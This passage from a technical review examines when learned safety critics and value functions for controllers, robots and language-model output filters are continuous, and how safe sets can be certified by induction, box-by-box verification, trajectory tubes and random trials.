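The guarantee compares two noisy policies, so it is useful only if the noisy expert still performs well. Maran and colleagues tested this with nine trained policies on three simulated tasks. In at least seven of the nine cases, even noise with a standard deviation close to half the width of the action range caused no significant drop in average return. This is encouraging for imitation, but average return can stay high despite rare failures. If an action is exactly at the limit of what is safe, symmetric noise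 makes it unsafe about half the time. Action noise also doesn't remove a jump between states that no action can influence, such as those of the puck just before it hits the wedge.

### Limiting how fast the controls can change

*On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems* (Cho and Kim, 2024) considers controllers whose actions can change only at a limited rate L. The value then depends on the current action as well as the state, because the controller cannot switch instantly to a better action. For discounted sums of rewards in continuous time, Cho and Kim prove that this value function is Lipschitz if the discount rate exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The value function without this rate limit needs the same condition, so limiting the controls does not by itself remove a jump. It does make the value less sensitive to the current action, with a slope of at most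 a constant divided by L.

The restricted value is never higher than the unrestricted one, because every permitted sequence of actions was also available before. As L increases, it rises towards the unrestricted value. In safety problems, likewise, a controller that can avoid failure for ever with slowly changing actions can also do so without that limit. The restricted safe set is therefore a subset of the original, but it may omit states from which only a sudden action would prevent failure.

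For example, the braking car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second if it can brake fully at once. If it starts without braking and its deceleration can increase by at most 10 metres per second squared each second, full braking takes half a second to build up and the car needs about 12.4 metres. If the limit is 100 instead, it needs about 10.25 metres.

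## What does a bound on the network's own smoothness prove?

Engineers can limit the critic's slope directly, which guarantees that its output changes gradually between neighbouring states. The limit proves nothing about the true value function without a separate bound on the critic's error.

### How layer constants multiply

A layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds fixed numbers and applies an activation function to each result. For straight-line distance, the Lipschitz constant of the multiplication is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Adding fixed numbers does not change distances, and common activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, do not increase them because their slopes are between 0 and 1. The product of the matrices' largest singular values is therefore an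 upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three layers:

- The first layer multiplies x₁ by 4 and x₂ by 1, then applies ReLU.
- The second layer multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 3, then applies ReLU.
- The third layer adds 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second.

The largest singular values are 4, 3 and 1, so their product gives a bound of 12. But the output is 1.2 × max(0, x₁) + 2.4 × max(0, x₂), and its steepest slope is √(1.2² + 2.4²), or about 2.68. The bound is too high because the first layer stretches x₁ the most and the second layer stretches the number from x₂ the most, so no input gets both stretches. In a deep network these excesses multiply, so a factor of 2 in each of ten layers makes the bound about 1,000 times too high.

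The product also doesn't depend on which units are active. A network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each of its two layers has a largest singular value of √2, which gives a bound of 2. The true constant is 1, because at most one of the two units is active at any x.

Some layers have a large Lipschitz constant or no finite one. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard deviation of 1, and avoids division by zero by adding a small number to the variance. If this number is 0.00001, a common choice, the layer's slope can reach about 316. Attention layers, which language models use, multiply parts of their input by each other. Like x², they have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set but not on an unbounded space.

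### Spectral normalisation and tighter bounds

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the product of the layers' constants is 1. A designer who wants a constant of 2.5 can multiply the output by 2.5. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the method also works for convolutional layers, because they are linear too. In the three-layer example, normalisation would reduce the steepest slope from 2.68 to 0.22, although the bound allows 1. A normalised network can therefore be much flatter than its designer intended.

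The usual way to find a matrix's largest singular value is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) warns that the intermediate results are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. If the estimate is 5% too low in each of four layers, the network's constant can exceed its target by 23%.

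The gradient penalty from the previous section is a looser alternative. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) describes the resulting smoothness as local and examines which samples the penalty should cover. Spectral normalisation gives a bound for every input if the singular values are accurate.

A better calculation can lower the bound for an existing network. LipSDP, a method that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews, uses known limits on the ratio between a change in a unit's output and the change in its input. For ReLU, these limits are 0 and 1. LipSDP writes the limits as quadratic inequalities, then searches for the smallest constant that they imply for the whole network. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.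 For the network that computes |x|, LipSDP gives exactly 1.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a restricted version of LipSDP because other researchers had found counterexamples to a more general version. Semidefinite programs also need a lot of time and memory for large networks, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is part of a line of research on reducing both. According to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), algorithms that compute the Lipschitz constant exactly take exponential time. Other methods bound the slope only within a chosen region, by tracking the range of values each unit can take there. All of these methods can improve the estimate of the critic's slope, but none uses information about the system the critic scores.

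### From the critic to the true value

A bound on the network is enough when the claim concerns only the network's output. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) gives an example from planning, where a generative model proposes a path as a list of waypoints and a learned barrier b scores each one. If b has Lipschitz constant L_b and neighbouring waypoints are at most ℓ apart, every point on the line between them is within ℓ/2 of a waypoint. So if b is at least L_b × ℓ/2 at every waypoint, it is at or above zero along the whole path. With L_b = 2 and waypoints 0.1 apart, the required score is 0.1. Proving that the path avoids real obstacles also requires b to be negative wherever there is an obstacle.

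Smoothness by itself proves little about whether a critic is correct. For example, a critic that outputs 1 at every state has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the lowest possible, but it classifies every state as safe, including those from which failure is certain.

To reach a conclusion about the true value function V, one also needs a number e such that the critic g never overestimates V by more than e. For any two states x and y:

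V(y) ≥ g(x) − L_g × (distance from x to y) − e

Here L_g is the critic's Lipschitz constant. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes such an error term explicitly. Its filter for language models needs a smooth toxicity classifier, so it replaces the original, less smooth classifier with a smooth substitute. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than η and the filter keeps the substitute's score at least ε below the toxicity threshold, the original's score stays at least ε − η below it. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.03, the remaining margin is 0.07.

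This calculation fails if the original classifier outputs only 0 or 1. A continuous substitute then has an error of at least ½, because the jump is 1. If the threshold is ½ and scores cannot be negative, the substitute's score is at most ½ below the threshold, so the error leaves no margin.

A critic's error is hard to bound by testing, because extending the bound from test points to all states requires the Lipschitz constant of V, which is usually unknown and does not exist if V jumps. For example, suppose the error is at most 0.05 at every test point, every state lies within 0.02 of a test point, and the critic and V each have a Lipschitz constant of 2.5. The error can then change by up to 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 per unit of distance, so it is at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.15 everywhere.

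However, only overestimates are dangerous. A continuous critic can stay below V everywhere, even at a jump, if its output falls while still on the safe side of the jump. Its Lipschitz constant then determines how many safe states it must reject, but proving that it never overestimates V requires a separate argument.

By contrast, smoothness in a network that helps define the problem can affect the true value function. Blondé and colleagues train a network to produce the reward. Constraining that network helps make the reward Lipschitz, but their bounds on the slope of the resulting Q-function also require Lipschitz dynamics, which the environment determines.

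Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, similarly observe that a policy's Lipschitz property typically holds when the policy is a neural network. This is reasonable because the claim is about the network. Their method trains a critic to match the gradients of the return as well as its values, and their proof that its updates converge requires γκ < 1. Here κ depends on the sensitivity of the dynamics and the policy, so making the critic smoother would not change it. They note that if the physics produces large gradients, the only remedy is to lower γ.

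### TAIL-Safe: a smooth critic for a robot arm

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, use a Lipschitz-constrained critic to monitor a robot arm that learned from demonstrations. A score h rates each state and action by whether the camera can see the target object, whether the image resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed. A small network, WeightNet, adjusts the weight of each criterion during the task, because the gripper inevitably hides the object during a grasp. The Q-function for the arm's fixed policy π is:

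Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′)) }

A positive value is meant to indicate that the policy will complete the task. If the critic gives a proposed action a negative value, the filter moves the action along the critic's gradient in steps of 0.05 until the value is no longer negative, for at most ten steps. To obtain failures without damaging the robot, Ahmed and Begum ran the policy about 500 times per task in a visual replica of the scene, and roughly 40% of the runs failed.

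They argue that small gripper movements change the three criteria gradually, so an action between two safe ones is probably safe. This argument concerns the current score, while Q depends on the rest of the run. A gripper may pass safely on either side of an object but hit it if it goes straight ahead. A smooth critic interpolates between the safe examples even if the true Q-function jumps between them.

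**The stated bound does not match the stated layers.** Ahmed and Begum state that their four-layer critic has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.5, and that spectral normalisation gives every layer a largest singular value of 1.0. The activation function, Softplus, has a slope of at most 1, so multiplying across the layers gives a bound of 1, not 2.5. Yet in 10,000 random tests, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 2.31, which is impossible for a network with a constant of 1. The critic may include a scaling factor that the paper does not describe, since Ahmed and Begum also tried constants of 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Inaccurate power iteration could also be the cause, but each layer would have to exceed its target by about 23%.

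The tests do not confirm the bound of 2.5 either, because the largest sampled ratio is only a lower bound on the true constant. Random tests are especially weak in high dimensions, and the critic has 157 inputs, 149 for the state and 8 for the action. If each test changed all of these inputs in a random direction, the measured slope would typically be less than a tenth of the steepest slope at that point.

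**The labels may contain a jump.** According to the paper's appendix, the last label of each run is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the labels for earlier steps follow from the equation above. If success and failure lie next to each other at the last step, a critic with a Lipschitz constant of 2.5 needs a band at least 2/2.5 = 0.8 wide to go from +1 to −1. The policy's translation commands run from −1 to 1, so if the critic uses the same units, the band covers 40% of a command's range. With a constant of 1, it would cover the whole range. The band can be narrower at earlier steps. For example, between labels of 0.2 and −0.6, a critic with a constant of 2.5 needs a band at least 0.32 wide.

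The experimental section instead defines each label as the lowest h over the rest of the run, without the final +1 or −1. These labels need not jump unless h or the robot's motion does, so the 0.8 band applies only to the version in the appendix. Contact between the gripper and an object could still cause a jump in either version.

**The recovery proof needs a different assumption.** Ahmed and Begum state in Proposition 1 that each small step along the gradient raises the critic's output by at least a certain amount. Their proof bounds the error of a straight-line approximation to Q by (L_Q/2) × (step length)², where L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of Q. This bound requires the gradient of Q, rather than Q itself, to have Lipschitz constant L_Q.

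The function Q(a) = 0.0265 × sin(94.2a) shows the difference. Its maximum slope is about 2.5, at a = 0. According to the proof, a step of 0.05 from there should raise Q by at least 0.12. Instead, the step passes the top of the wave and ends at the bottom, lowering Q by 0.0265.

The proof can be repaired for this kind of network because the slope of Softplus also changes at a limited rate, at most 1.25 for the version used here. If each weight matrix has a largest singular value of 1 and the output is multiplied by 2.5, the gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most 3 × 1.25 × 2.5, or about 9.4. A step of 0.05 then raises the critic's output whenever the gradient is longer than about 0.23. The repaired result still applies only to the critic's score, and the action's true safety can fall while that score rises.

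**Most of the improvement came from another component.** The filter needs the slope to be large enough to follow, while a Lipschitz bound only prevents it from being too large. Ahmed and Begum therefore add an energy-shaping term to the training loss. Near an action a* from a successful run, it penalises the critic if Q exceeds 1 − α × (distance from a to a*). This produces a hill with its peak at the demonstrated action. They tested the filter from 200 unsafe starting states, with a step size of 0.2:

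| Critic | Successful recoveries | Mean gradient | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 20% | 0.036 | 170 |
| Lipschitz constraint | 35% | 0.041 | 67 |
| Lipschitz constraint and energy shaping | 100% | 0.802 | 2 |

Energy shaping accounts for 65 of the 80 percentage points gained. The experiment did not test energy shaping alone, so it cannot show whether the Lipschitz constraint was still necessary. In a separate comparison, a safety classifier with the same Lipschitz architecture detected unsafe states well, but 97.4% of its gradients in the unsafe region were close to zero and only 6.9% of its recovery attempts succeeded. An attempt counted as successful if a reference Q-function gave the new action a positive value, so the comparison did not measure completed grasps.

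The physical robot results are more direct evidence that the filter is useful. With 50 runs per condition, success rose from 25% to 100% when picking up a sweet and from 20% to 100% when moving an object to a bowl. The 25% must be a rounding or reporting error, since a quarter of 50 is not a whole number. For each task, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The objects were within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations.

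Ahmed and Begum also report that their replica predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures observed in reality. They suggest that the learned safe set may be slightly optimistic near contact boundaries. A true Q-function is likely to jump there, but the replica did not simulate contact forces, so its own errors could also explain the result. A bound on the critic's slope would not prevent the jumps or the replica's errors.

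The paper relies too much on the bound in one place, where it argues that small errors in the rendered images cannot suddenly flip the safety classification, because the critic is Lipschitz. With a constant of 2.5, an input error of 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.025, which prevents a flip if the output is 0.1 but not if it is 0.02. Also, the critic's visual input is a list of 128 numbers from an image encoder, and a physical error of 5 millimetres may become a much larger error in those numbers.

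Elsewhere, Ahmed and Begum call their result an "empirical safe set" and do not claim that the robot is certain to stay inside it. They also describe the critic's gradient as a heuristic substitute for the direction that increases safety, since they have no model of the dynamics.

### CALF-Wrapper: a guarantee from the fallback

A proof can use a critic without assuming that the critic's values are accurate. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned base policy with a fallback policy already known to reach a goal set and stay there. Its method, CALF-Wrapper, uses the critic to decide which policy acts at each step.

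The wrapper stores a reference value, initially the critic's output at the starting state. If the current output exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the base policy acts and the current output becomes the new reference. Otherwise the base policy acts with a small probability ρ_t, and the fallback acts the rest of the time. The fallback always acts inside the goal set. The designer chooses ρ_t so that its sum over all steps is finite.

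The first theorem assumes that the critic's output has an upper limit and that the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state. The main argument takes three steps:

1. Each time the critic selects the base policy, the reference rises by at least ν. If the output starts at −100 and cannot exceed 0, and ν is 5, this can happen at most 20 times.
2. Because the probabilities ρ_t have a finite sum, the number of random selections is also finite, with probability 1.
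3. After the last selection of the base policy, the fallback acts at every step and brings the system to the goal with the probability that it already guaranteed.

None of these steps compares the critic with the true value function or requires either of them to be continuous. The steps work for any critic whose output has an upper limit, even one that has learned nothing, and the designer can impose that limit by clipping. The critic's accuracy does affect performance, but Malaniya and colleagues report that the return falls substantially only when they add large errors to the critic.

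The second theorem of Malaniya and colleagues bounds the expected distance from the goal and the time needed to reach it, and it requires a continuous critic. The proof requires the critic to have a lowest output over all starting states within some distance of the goal. The set of states where the critic's output is at least that value must also be bounded, because the base policy may act there. They point out that standard networks are continuous, since they combine continuous layers. If that set is unbounded, the designer can change the critic far from all the training states without retraining it.

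Here a property of the network justifies an assumption about it. The theorem does not assume that the true value function is continuous, so a jump in that function would not invalidate the proof. But the bound can be loose. If the critic can select the base policy at most 20 times, the expected number of random selections is at most 10, and the fallback never increases the expected distance from the goal, the bound is 32 times δ. Here δ is an upper limit on both the starting distance and the distance after any base-policy action.

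The guarantee also does not ensure safety. If the fallback can recover from every state, a finite number of bad actions does not change where the system ends up, but even one of them can cause a collision. Malaniya and colleagues state that CALF-Wrapper neither detects nor prevents constraint violations. A comparable safety guarantee would need a fallback that avoids failure, and a check that each base-policy action leaves the system in a state from which the fallback can still avoid it.

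### Safety values for language models

Researchers have recently applied the same value functions to language models, where continuity is harder to justify. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats text generation as a system whose state is a hidden vector, the list of numbers the model computes at its 20th layer for the latest token (a word or part of a word). The margin is 0.5 minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. The value is the lowest margin before the end of the response, and a network learns it using the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.99.

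For Llama2-7b, the monitor correctly identified 98% of unsafe responses and 75% of safe ones. When the value is too low, a filter samples random changes to the hidden vector and applies the one with the highest value. Across five models, the filter made 54% to 85% of responses inoffensive for prompts that had otherwise produced offensive ones.

Karnik and Bansal state no continuity assumption and impose no Lipschitz bound on the value network, which uses ReLU and layer normalisation. The true value probably jumps, because they assume the model always outputs the most likely next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the hidden vector can change which one is output, and with it the whole continuation. A robot policy that switches between two routes produces jumps in the same way.

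The hidden vector also leaves out information about earlier tokens that the model stores and uses later. As in the maze experiment, a smoother critic cannot make up for information missing from the state.

Steering also takes the critic far from its training data. For Qwen2-1.5B, the filter searched for changes of length up to 100, although the longest hidden vector recorded at that layer had length 80. A critic that is accurate near ordinary hidden vectors could still be wrong that far from them. Steering still often worked by the classifier's standard, but the responses were less closely related to the prompts than those from two older methods.

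In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to estimate a safety Q-function from text. In one test, the model reads a description of a simulated car's surroundings and chooses whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% when using a filter with direct access to the car's state.

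The critic approved 44% of the actions after which the recovery policy failed to keep the car safe. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the critic overestimates the policy's ability to recover. This does not show that the true Q-function jumps, since the critic's estimates may reflect what a better recovery policy could achieve.

Their main text states no continuity assumption either, and a Lipschitz bound would need a suitable distance between texts. In another of their tests, a shopping assistant has to keep a basket within a budget of 50 dollars. Adding one digit can turn a 9-dollar item into a 90-dollar one, so two almost identical descriptions can have very different values, even if the value changes gradually with the price.

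In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train barriers on hidden vectors and explicitly assume that the barriers are continuously differentiable and that the hidden vector's evolution is locally Lipschitz over one step. A designer can satisfy the first assumption by choosing smooth activation functions, but the second depends on the language model and the tokens it selects.

Their labels cause another problem, because every token in an unsafe response is labeled unsafe. If a safe and an unsafe response to the same question begin with the same words, the hidden vectors for those words are identical but have opposite labels. No barrier can fit both labels, however steep it is. Tran and colleagues accordingly say that their guarantees depend on whether the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

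Singh and colleagues make an even stronger smoothness assumption, that the toxicity classifier is twice continuously differentiable. They also treat the layers of a language model as a continuous process in time and leave out token sampling. They claim guarantees only for this simplified model and its toxicity score, not for the behaviour of a deployed language model.

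## How can a safe set be certified when the true value function may jump?

An engineer can certify that a set of states is safe without knowing the true value function at any of them. One way is to check that a learned function is a valid certificate. Another is to simulate a trajectory and bound how far the real system can stray from it. A third is to run many random trials and bound the share of unsafe states. All three methods work even if the true value function jumps, although the first two usually rely on Lipschitz dynamics.

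### Proof by induction

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, give two conditions under which a Q-function is a valid safety filter. With the signs used here, they are:

1. If Q(s, a) ≥ 0, then margin(s) ≥ 0.
2. If Q(s, a) ≥ 0, then some action a′ satisfies Q(f(s, a), a′) ≥ 0.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the filter approves the first action, so Q(s₀, a₀) ≥ 0. By condition 1, s₀ is not a failure. By condition 2, the next state s₁ has at least one action a₁ with Q(s₁, a₁) ≥ 0, which the filter can approve. The same argument applies to s₁ and a₁ and to every later step, so the system never fails and the filter always has an action it can approve.

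The argument uses only the sign of Q, so Q can differ from the true Q-function by any amount. It also works for a function of the state alone. In the clipped system, which multiplies its state x by 1.15 at each step, the true value for a margin of x + 0.5 jumps at 0. But the function B(x) = x certifies the whole safe set, because if x is at least 0, the margin is at least 0.5 and the next state is also at least 0. B has a Lipschitz constant of 1, although the true value function has none.

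A critic that is negative everywhere also satisfies both conditions, because its certified set is empty. A verification result is therefore informative only if it includes the size of the certified set.

A reach-avoid problem needs a further condition, because a system can stay in the positive region forever without reaching the target. It is enough to find a quantity that must change by some minimum amount at every step until the system arrives. In the one-dimensional reach-avoid example, position is such a quantity. If the system starts at least δ to the left of the balance point at 0.5 and the controller pushes left, the position falls by at least 0.01δ per step whatever the disturbance does. Before arrival it never falls by more than 0.025 in one step, so the system cannot jump over the target, which is 1 wide.

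Whether some action can keep a system inside a set depends on the set and the dynamics, not on the function used to describe the set. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, use this fact to build a filter from set membership alone. They start with a set known to be safe, try random actions from each sampled state, and record whether the system is still in the set after a short lookahead. A network trained on these labels learns a hyperplane for each state that separates approved actions from rejected ones. A longer lookahead makes the filter intervene earlier, but it can leave no approved action. The labels also miss trajectories that leave the set and return before the lookahead ends. The theory assumes Lipschitz dynamics.

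### Checking a learned Q-function

Tests cannot cover every state and action, so a verifier treats the network as a system of equations and searches for a counterexample. A counterexample is a state and action with Q ≥ 0 for which either the margin is negative or every next action has a negative Q. If the verifier proves that none exists, the conditions hold everywhere in the region.

The search is possible because a ReLU unit is linear in each of two cases, on and off. The solver records each unit's case with a variable that is 0 or 1. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the verifier first bounds each unit's input and fixes the variables of units that are always on or always off. The best next action in condition 2 is also hard to compute, so Li, Hu and colleagues train a policy to choose actions with good Q-values and check only the action it chooses. If that action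 passes, condition 2 holds. If it fails, another action might still pass, so the verifier can reject a valid filter but never accept an invalid one.

The critic computes two eight-dimensional vectors, one from the state and one from the state and action together, and takes their dot product. It uses this form because, over a short time step, an action changes the value by roughly the gradient of V times the action's effect on the state, and ordinary networks represent such products poorly. This reasoning assumes that V has a gradient, but it only guides the design. The verifier checks the finished critic the same way whether or not V jumps.

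Training starts with the discounted safety equation and continues on counterexamples that the verifier finds. Each correction tends to shrink the approved set, and with an ordinary network almost none of the set remained. The table gives the set's size, apparently as a fraction of all states and actions considered. In a double integrator, the controller sets the acceleration of a point.

| System | New critic after fine-tuning | New critic, verified | Ordinary network, verified |
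|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.785 | 0.529 | 0 |
| Double integrator in two dimensions | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0 |
| Unicycle | 0.768 | 0.690 | 0 |
| Robot arm | 0.664 | 0.496 | 0 |

Before fine-tuning, the critic classified some hazardous states as safe in all four systems, so verification corrected real errors. But the systems are small, with three to six inputs including the actions, so a grid could handle them too. The critic has only 2,560 adjustable parameters, and the paper reports no running times, which makes it hard to judge how far the method would scale.

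Li, Hu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, but the induction never uses this assumption. In practice, the solver must be able to represent the dynamics, which is easiest when they are linear, as in three of the four systems.

### Checking a barrier box by box

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, verify a barrier network B in continuous time. B has to be negative at every forbidden state, and at every allowed state some action must satisfy:

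rate of change of B + 0.5 × B ≥ 0

The rate of change of B is its gradient times the velocity of the state. The verifier divides the state space into boxes and calculates a range for B, its gradient and the velocity within each box. Suppose that, in a one-dimensional box, the gradient is between 1 and 2, the velocity under the chosen action is between −0.1 and 0.3, and B is between 0.5 and 0.6. The left-hand side is then at least 2 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the whole box passes. If B could be as low as 0.3, the lower bound would be −0.05, and the verifier would split the box and check the smaller boxes.

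The three worst cases may never occur at the same state, so a box can fail the check even though the condition holds throughout it. Smaller boxes reduce this problem. If a box still fails at the minimum size, its centre becomes a new training point.

The range of the gradient is a local Lipschitz bound on the network. As the previous section explained, such a bound does not constrain the true value function, but it can be part of a proof here because the network itself is the certificate. The proof also requires a guaranteed range for the velocity. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating this range from a Taylor expansion or estimating it from samples. Only the Taylor expansion gives a proof, because samples can miss the extremes.

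They tested the method on a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 36 hidden units:

| Method | Total time | Test points that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with spacing 0.05 | 104 s | 0.0064% |
| Neural barrier without verification | 585 s | 0.0013% |
| Exact logical solver | 5,312 s, stopped unfinished | 0.77% |
| Box-by-box verification | 1,214 s | 0% |

Each verification took 16.2 seconds on average. The pendulum example shows that training alone can leave violations, but it does not show that a network is the better choice for small systems, since the grid was much faster and found a larger safe set.

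The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If every box were 0.01 wide, the pendulum's state space would need about 630,000 boxes. A second task, moving a point robot with four state variables around an obstacle, would need about 6.4 billion over the allowed positions and speeds. Adaptive splitting avoids most of this work when large boxes pass, but the paper gives no verification times for the second task. The paper's guarantee also applies only to a controller that can change its action continuously. Real controllers act at intervals, and Wang and colleagues describe this gap as an open problem. The induction for Q-functions has no such gap if f describes one full control interval and failures between updates are excluded separately.

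### Following a tube of trajectories

Li and colleagues (2024) use their discounted reach-avoid value to train a policy. To certify a state, they simulate the policy from that state without disturbances and record its actions. They then consider a real system that starts within ε_x of that state, takes the same actions, and meets a disturbance of size at most ε_d at each step.

Let L_f and L_d be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics in the state and in the disturbance. One step multiplies the gap between the real and simulated trajectories by at most L_f and adds at most L_d × ε_d. After t steps, the gap is therefore at most:

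Δ_t = L_fᵗ × ε_x + (1 + L_f + … + L_fᵗ⁻¹) × L_d × ε_d

The possible real trajectories form a tube around the simulated one. If r and the margin have Lipschitz constants L_r and L_m, every trajectory in the tube reaches the target safely if, for some step t:

- r(s_t) − L_r × Δ_t is positive.
- margin(s_k) − L_m × Δ_k is positive for every step k up to t.

Here s_t and s_k are the simulated states. The calculation uses neither the critic nor the true value function, so errors in the critic cannot invalidate the proof, though they can waste simulations. The proof also holds if the policy switches abruptly, because both trajectories take the recorded actions.

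The tube can widen quickly. With L_f = 1.2, an initial error grows 15-fold in 15 steps and 237-fold in 30, so an error of 0.1 becomes 1.5 and then 24. The disturbance term reaches 72 times L_d × ε_d after 15 steps and 1,182 times after 30. In many systems the tube widens more slowly. A double integrator with steps of 0.1 seconds has an L_f of about 1.05, which gives growth factors of 2.1 after 15 steps and 4.5 after 30.

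Recorded actions also cannot correct errors as they arise. In the one-dimensional reach-avoid example, the whole tube must be inside the target at the same step. Even with no initial error, it can do so only from starting states below about −0.25. The method therefore certifies about 70% of the true set, which runs from −2 to 0.5. It certifies nothing near the jump, where the system needs too many steps to reach the target.

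A second version of the method replaces the round tube with tighter linear limits on each state variable and finds the worst state within them using second-order cone programming, a type of optimisation with efficient solvers. This is slower but usually certifies more. Both versions ran at about 10 checks per second, and the computation for one check grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of steps. Covering a whole 12-dimensional region with balls of radius 0.1 would still take an enormous number of checks, so the method is most practical for the area around a robot's current state.

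The tests used a drone race (12 state variables, 15-step horizon) and a highway manoeuvre (10 state variables, 30-step horizon). In both, the controlled vehicle had to overtake another vehicle whose acceleration was uncertain.

| Starting states | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| States with a positive critic value | 88.9% success | 99.2% success |
| States certified by the second version | 100% success | 100% success |

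About one in nine starting states that the drone's critic accepted led to failure, so certification removed a substantial error. Policies from other learning methods succeeded in only 88.5% to 99.5% of runs from the certified states. The certificate applies to a particular sequence of actions, so these failures don't contradict it. The simulated disturbances were random, so the perfect scores are consistent with the worst-case guarantee but don't test it directly.

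Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starting states and report success from all of them. However, they excluded a few crashes as outliers, attributing them to low batteries or to sunlight interfering with the motion-tracking cameras. Excluding these crashes is reasonable for testing the mathematics, since the model includes neither problem, but not for estimating how often the drone would crash in use. Even without the excluded crashes, 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

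A finite simulation also cannot show by itself that a system will never fail. For that, the tube has to end inside a set already known to be safe, such as one that a fallback policy can keep the system in.

### Random trials

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, replace certainty at every state with a limit on the share of unsafe states. They choose a set S, usually the states where the critic exceeds some threshold, and draw N independent random states from it. They simulate the learned policy from each one and count the failures, k. If ε and β satisfy the following inequality, then at most a fraction ε of S is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β:

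sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε. When this probability is tiny, the result is strong evidence against a failure rate of ε or more.

If no trials fail, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, so N has to be about ln(1/β)/ε. For ε = 0.00001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this takes 3,684,118 trials. The formula doesn't include the number of state variables or any Lipschitz constant, because the method uses only whether each trial failed.

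Lin and Bansal derive the formula in two ways, by scenario optimisation and by conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation chooses the best solution that satisfies a random sample of constraints, and here it discards the k constraints that failed. Conformal prediction ranks the sampled outcomes and uses the ranks to bound a new one. They prove that split conformal prediction, the usual form, is a special case of the scenario method, so both give the same guarantee.

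Allowing some failures can enlarge the certified set considerably. In Lin and Bansal's main example, three cars with nine state variables between them must not collide. With no failures allowed, the method certified 56% of the state space at 99.999% safety. With a lower threshold, which allowed some failures, it certified 81% at 99.974%. In a harder task, a rocket with six state variables had to land without entering no-go zones. No threshold gave a usable set at 99.99% safety at first. After Lin and Bansal retrained the critic on simulated outcomes, they could certify 19% of the state space.

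Strictly, the formula applies to a set chosen before the trials. If an engineer tries 1,000 thresholds on the same data, the risk of being misled by at least one of them can be up to 1,000 times larger, but with β = 10⁻¹⁶ it is still at most 10⁻¹³.

A rare failure region can remain after all these trials, and it can be wide even though its volume is tiny. In nine dimensions, a cube that fills 0.00001 of the state space has sides 28% as long as the full range of each variable. The guarantee is an average over random starting states, but a robot may start in this region much more often, for example because its controller keeps pushing against a safety filter. If the robot is up to 1,000 times as likely as the random draw to start in some places, the bound on its failure rate rises from 0.001% to 1%. Lin and Bansal also leave worst-case disturbances to future work, so the trials provide no evidence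 of safety against an adversary that the simulation omits.

### Does a continuous certificate exist?

In discrete time, a continuous certificate exists whenever the safe set is closed, meaning that it includes its whole edge. One example is the signed distance to that edge, positive inside the set, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Some action always keeps the system in the safe set, so the signed distance satisfies the sign conditions for the induction no matter how sharply the true value jumps. But an engineer would need to know the safe set already to calculate this distance.

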